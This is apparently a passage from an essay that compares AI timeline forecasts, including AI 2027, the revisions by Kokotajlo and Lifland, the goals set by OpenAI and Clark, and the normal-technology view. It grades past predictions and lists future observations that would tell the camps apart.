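In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as AI that can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The team estimated that people working without AI help would typically need about four years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. They expected AI to make methods improve five times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived, which would cut the four years to about ten months.

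Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a later note to *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly an 80% chance of slower progress. A 2027 without the events in the scenario would therefore have been weak evidence against the original forecast.

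It would be much stronger evidence against the latest one. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The table shows how the dates moved. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
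|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Kokotajlo (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the November change. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a forecaster who revises every quarter can always have a recent forecast that looks good, so anyone scoring the forecasts should grade each version separately.

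The November condition is hard for an outsider to check. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company "would rather fire all their human researchers" and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI, and no company has to make that choice. But OpenAI has asked its staff about a milder one. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. If OpenAI asked this every year, with no AI at all as the alternative, outsiders could see how close the answer was to 100%.

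The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns, and that OpenAI has called for a slower pace without committing to specific measures. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the team could blame such delays. They could prevent that argument by saying now how long a pause must last to void the forecast.

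Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Tadepalli thinks extra chips for experiments may explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does. If so, less of the acceleration will be self-reinforcing.

The team also give a 35–65% chance that AI "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only AI research, so its findings provide no evidence about whether a superhuman researcher would soon lead to AI that surpasses experts in other fields. People who expect slow progress mainly doubt this step, because they think AI needs data from those fields. The objection is good, but it applies only to the second forecast.

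Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects fast progress but is more cautious about 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, though, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 is 60% under the AI Futures Project's forecast and 2% under the normal-technology forecast. If none arrives, a reader who began at even odds between the two would now put the probability that the project's forecast is right at 29%. If people who expect transformative AI put the chance of a 2027 arrival at only 25% on average, the same reader would still put the probability of their broader forecast at 43%. A miss in 2027 would therefore count much more against the project's forecast than against the general expectation that AI will transform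 the economy.

### Dates from OpenAI, Clark and Amodei

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". The company defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

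The definition does not say how often the system must succeed. In OpenAI's November figures, the 50% time horizon on its own research tasks was about three hours. By the reliability curve used earlier for METR's tests, agents with that horizon would finish about 11% of tasks that take a person three working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's announcement is true if an intern has to complete only some tasks that take a person several days, but probably false if it has to complete most of them.

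OpenAI's 2028 goal is even vaguer. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. No threshold defines "less", and OpenAI will judge the result itself. Outsiders could judge it if OpenAI named a sample of research questions in advance and let evaluators see how much help the system received.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research without humans by the end of 2028 at 60%. This condition is stricter than OpenAI's, since OpenAI still plans for people to supervise. Evaluators with access to a company could check whether it has been met, but they would first need to know whether someone who approves the budget or chooses the overall goal counts as involved. If the date passed without such research, that would not refute a 60% forecast, but it would weaken support for Clark's view, especially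 if such research were still far off.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Because he said "could", this is a warning that no outcome by May 2030 can strictly disprove. US agencies publish the unemployment rate but do not count entry-level white-collar jobs as a category.

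The two numbers also imply different amounts of job loss. Suppose there are 15 million such jobs in the United States. If half disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 4.4 percentage points, from less than 5% to less than 10%. Reaching 20% would also require heavy job losses among experienced workers.

### How the *AI 2027* authors graded themselves

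For their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace of progress for each of 15 numerical predictions about 2025. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

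Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, or roughly 65%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the 65% figure because they are most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and the benchmark and revenue predictions measure that more directly.

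The choice changes the implied dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those two numbers by the pace gives the new dates.

| Pace | Start of the takeoff | End of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

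The main criticism concerned uplift, the speed-up of AI research by AI. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, yet it had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this low score came mainly from a mistaken starting point. For example, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, but it actually reached 1.25. It would seem to have made a sixth of the predicted gain. If researchers then learned that uplift had started at 1.05, the true gain would be two-thirds of the prediction.

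The reply is fair about the rate of change, but the estimated level was still wrong. The AI Futures Project team acknowledges that it made the original estimate before METR published a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and that it remains very uncertain about uplift.

A commenter on the Second Thoughts article raised a more serious problem. *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and a sudden break afterwards, and being right about the ordinary progress does not show that the break will happen. Both camps expected AI to behave much like a normal technology in 2025, so the grade mostly tests the scenario's timing. The article claims that the two camps' predictions do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear earlier if people look for it carefully.

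Some of the qualitative predictions were too vague to grade well. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace, but readers of their grading objected that the scenario did not say how often a "frequently" updated model would change. Another reader pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its developers' goals until something goes wrong.

The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 are now due, and the early results are mixed. It predicted that a leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts Anthropic's figure at $47 billion in May, after months of very fast growth, so that prediction has probably come true. The scenario also predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast, and by the AI Futures Project's November estimate this is ahead of schedule.

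The team's model of coding time horizons has done much worse. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete three-week tasks, or about 120 hours of work, 80% of the time. METR's latest 27-hour result corresponds to about 7 hours at 80% reliability on the curve used above. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 120 hours about 15 months late. If both this estimate and the uplift estimate are right, AI can greatly speed up research before it can reliably complete long tasks alone, and time horizons would be a poor guide to when research accelerates.

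### Grading the normal-technology forecast

Nobody seems to have graded the normal-technology forecast in a comparable way, and doing so would be hard because Narayanan and Kapoor give few dates and no probabilities. A rough attempt could start with the claims discussed in earlier sections. Their expectation of small effects on productivity and total employment has held so far. Their expectation that AI would not discover new science independently by early 2029, which the *AI 2027* authors shared, has failed in mathematics. Their claim that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting has no deadline.

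*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to judge, and it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. This is a useful model for Narayanan and Kapoor, who could do the same without writing a scenario of their own. For example, they could say how much work employers would have to delegate to AI by 2030 for adoption to count as fast.

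### Observations in order of date

The table lists observations from this and earlier sections. "Strong" means the stated result would substantially change the relative odds of the two forecasts. In most of these cases, not seeing the result would change the odds much less.

| Due | Observation | Transformative-AI forecast | Normal-technology forecast | Publisher and delay | Latest reading | Separation |
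|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | US productivity growth in 2026 | Little change yet | Little change | BLS, two to three months | 2.1% in 2025 | None |
| May 2027 | 50% time horizon above 80 hours | Likely | Possible | METR, weeks or months after a model's release | 27 hours | Weak |
| November 2027 | AI's effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic | Nearly fourfold | Modestly above today's | METR, about a month, if it repeats its assessment | 1.7 times | Strong if a second company shows the same |
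| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely, according to the AI Futures Project | Very unlikely | No regular publisher | No company reports one | Strong |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated researcher | Likely | Possible under a loose definition | OpenAI, whenever it chooses | Company says it has met its "intern" goal | Weak |
| End of 2028 | AI research without humans | 60%, according to Clark | Very unlikely | No regular publisher | People still set OpenAI's priorities | Strong |
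| End of 2028 | AI finishes half of month-long research tasks | About as likely as not | Unlikely | AI companies, irregularly | About three hours at OpenAI | Strong |
| Early 2029 | Strong AGI | More likely than not, on the newest dates | Very unlikely | No agreed judge | Not achieved | Strong |
| Early 2030 | Average productivity growth, 2020–29, which settles the Brynjolfsson–Gordon wager | About 2% or more | About 2% | BLS, two to three months | 2.2% | None near 2% |
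| Early 2030 | US GDP growth, 2025–29, for the economists' survey | Ordinary or higher | About 2.5% | Bureau of Economic Analysis, about a month | About 2.4% when the survey began | Weak |
| March 2030 | Productivity growth above 5% in both 2028 and 2029 | Possible | Extremely unlikely | BLS, two to three months | 2.1% in the past year | Strong |
| May 2030 | Unemployment of 10% or more without an ordinary recession | Possible | Very unlikely | BLS, about a week | Below 5% in May 2026 | Strong |
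| Late 2030 | Approval of rentosertib | Possible | Possible | Drug regulators, within days | In Phase 3 | None |
| End of 2030 | Share of US firms using AI | 60% or more | About 60% | Census Bureau, weeks | 24.6% | None |
| End of 2030 | A tenth of paid work delegated to AI | Plausible | Very unlikely | No regular publisher | No direct measure | Strong |

The early 2029 test is more useful now than when the two camps wrote their joint essay, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's new dates imply that strong AGI will probably arrive before 2029 unless companies slow down. If they now see a 35% chance that it won't arrive by then, and the normal-technology camp sees a 95% chance, a reader who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts would put Kokotajlo and Lifland's at 27% after seeing no strong AGI. With the illustrative figures for the joint essay, that reader would have put it at 39%.

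Statistical agencies publish data for only two of the strong tests in the table, those on productivity and unemployment, and both measures may respond late. The tests that could be settled earlier depend mostly on companies' willingness to share data.

### Reading AI research and growth together

No single result in the table tests the whole chain from faster AI research to a larger economy, but two results read together test more of it.

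| | Ordinary economic growth | Fast economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research speeds up little** | Favours the normal-technology forecast | Fits neither forecast well |
| **AI research speeds up greatly** | Both sides could claim it | Favours the transformative-AI forecast |

If research and economic growth both accelerate, that will be strong evidence against the normal-technology forecast. Its supporters could still argue that building data centres caused the boom. Economists could test this by checking whether output per hour is also rising quickly in industries that neither build nor supply data centres.

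If neither accelerates even though AI does nearly all of the research, the feedback loop in *AI 2027* will have failed. If people still do most of the research, the automation may just be late.

Fast economic growth without much faster AI research would surprise both camps. Growth of 3% or 4% could come from companies quickly adopting existing AI, as in Goldman Sachs's forecast. That would be evidence against slow adoption, but not evidence that AI research has to speed up first. Growth above 10% would be closer to the models in which AI automates production and machines build more machines. The transformative-AI camp would then have correctly predicted the size of the change but not its cause.

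If AI research speeds up greatly while the economy grows as usual, both sides could claim to be right. Transformative-AI forecasters would say that the boom is still coming, since AI companies use their best systems on their own research first. Normal-technology forecasters would say that adoption is slow, as they predicted. The latest figures already look like a mild version of this case. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, while US productivity is growing at 2.1%.

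This case would be easier to interpret with a third measurement, a test of AI against professionals on a random sample of ordinary work in fields such as accounting, law and engineering. If AI outperformed the professionals but employers still hardly used it, adoption would be the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If AI were superhuman only at AI research, *AI 2027* would be wrong that such AI soon surpasses experts in other fields. That result would also support Narayanan's view that AI has to learn many skills through use.

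The two camps would also have to agree on definitions before the results come in. "Fast research" could mean that evaluators with inside access find AI has at least tripled the pace of progress at two companies for a full year. "Fast growth" could mean two consecutive years of US productivity growth above 5%, as in the earlier test. Because BLS revises its figures, the camps should say whether they will use the first estimate or the one published a year later.

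The most important term to settle is the delay between fast research and fast growth. Mowshowitz notes that people use "timelines" for different events, including the creation of a system and its effect on the physical world. A forecaster who gives a date only for the first can keep postponing the second. Suppose the transformative-AI camp gives a 70% chance that fast growth begins within three years of fast research, and the normal-technology camp gives it 5%. If three years pass with ordinary growth, a reader who gave the two forecasts even odds when research sped up should then give the transformative-AI forecast only about 24%. If research reaches the threshold at the end of 2028, the three years end with 2031, and BLS will publish the first annual figures for that year in March 2032.
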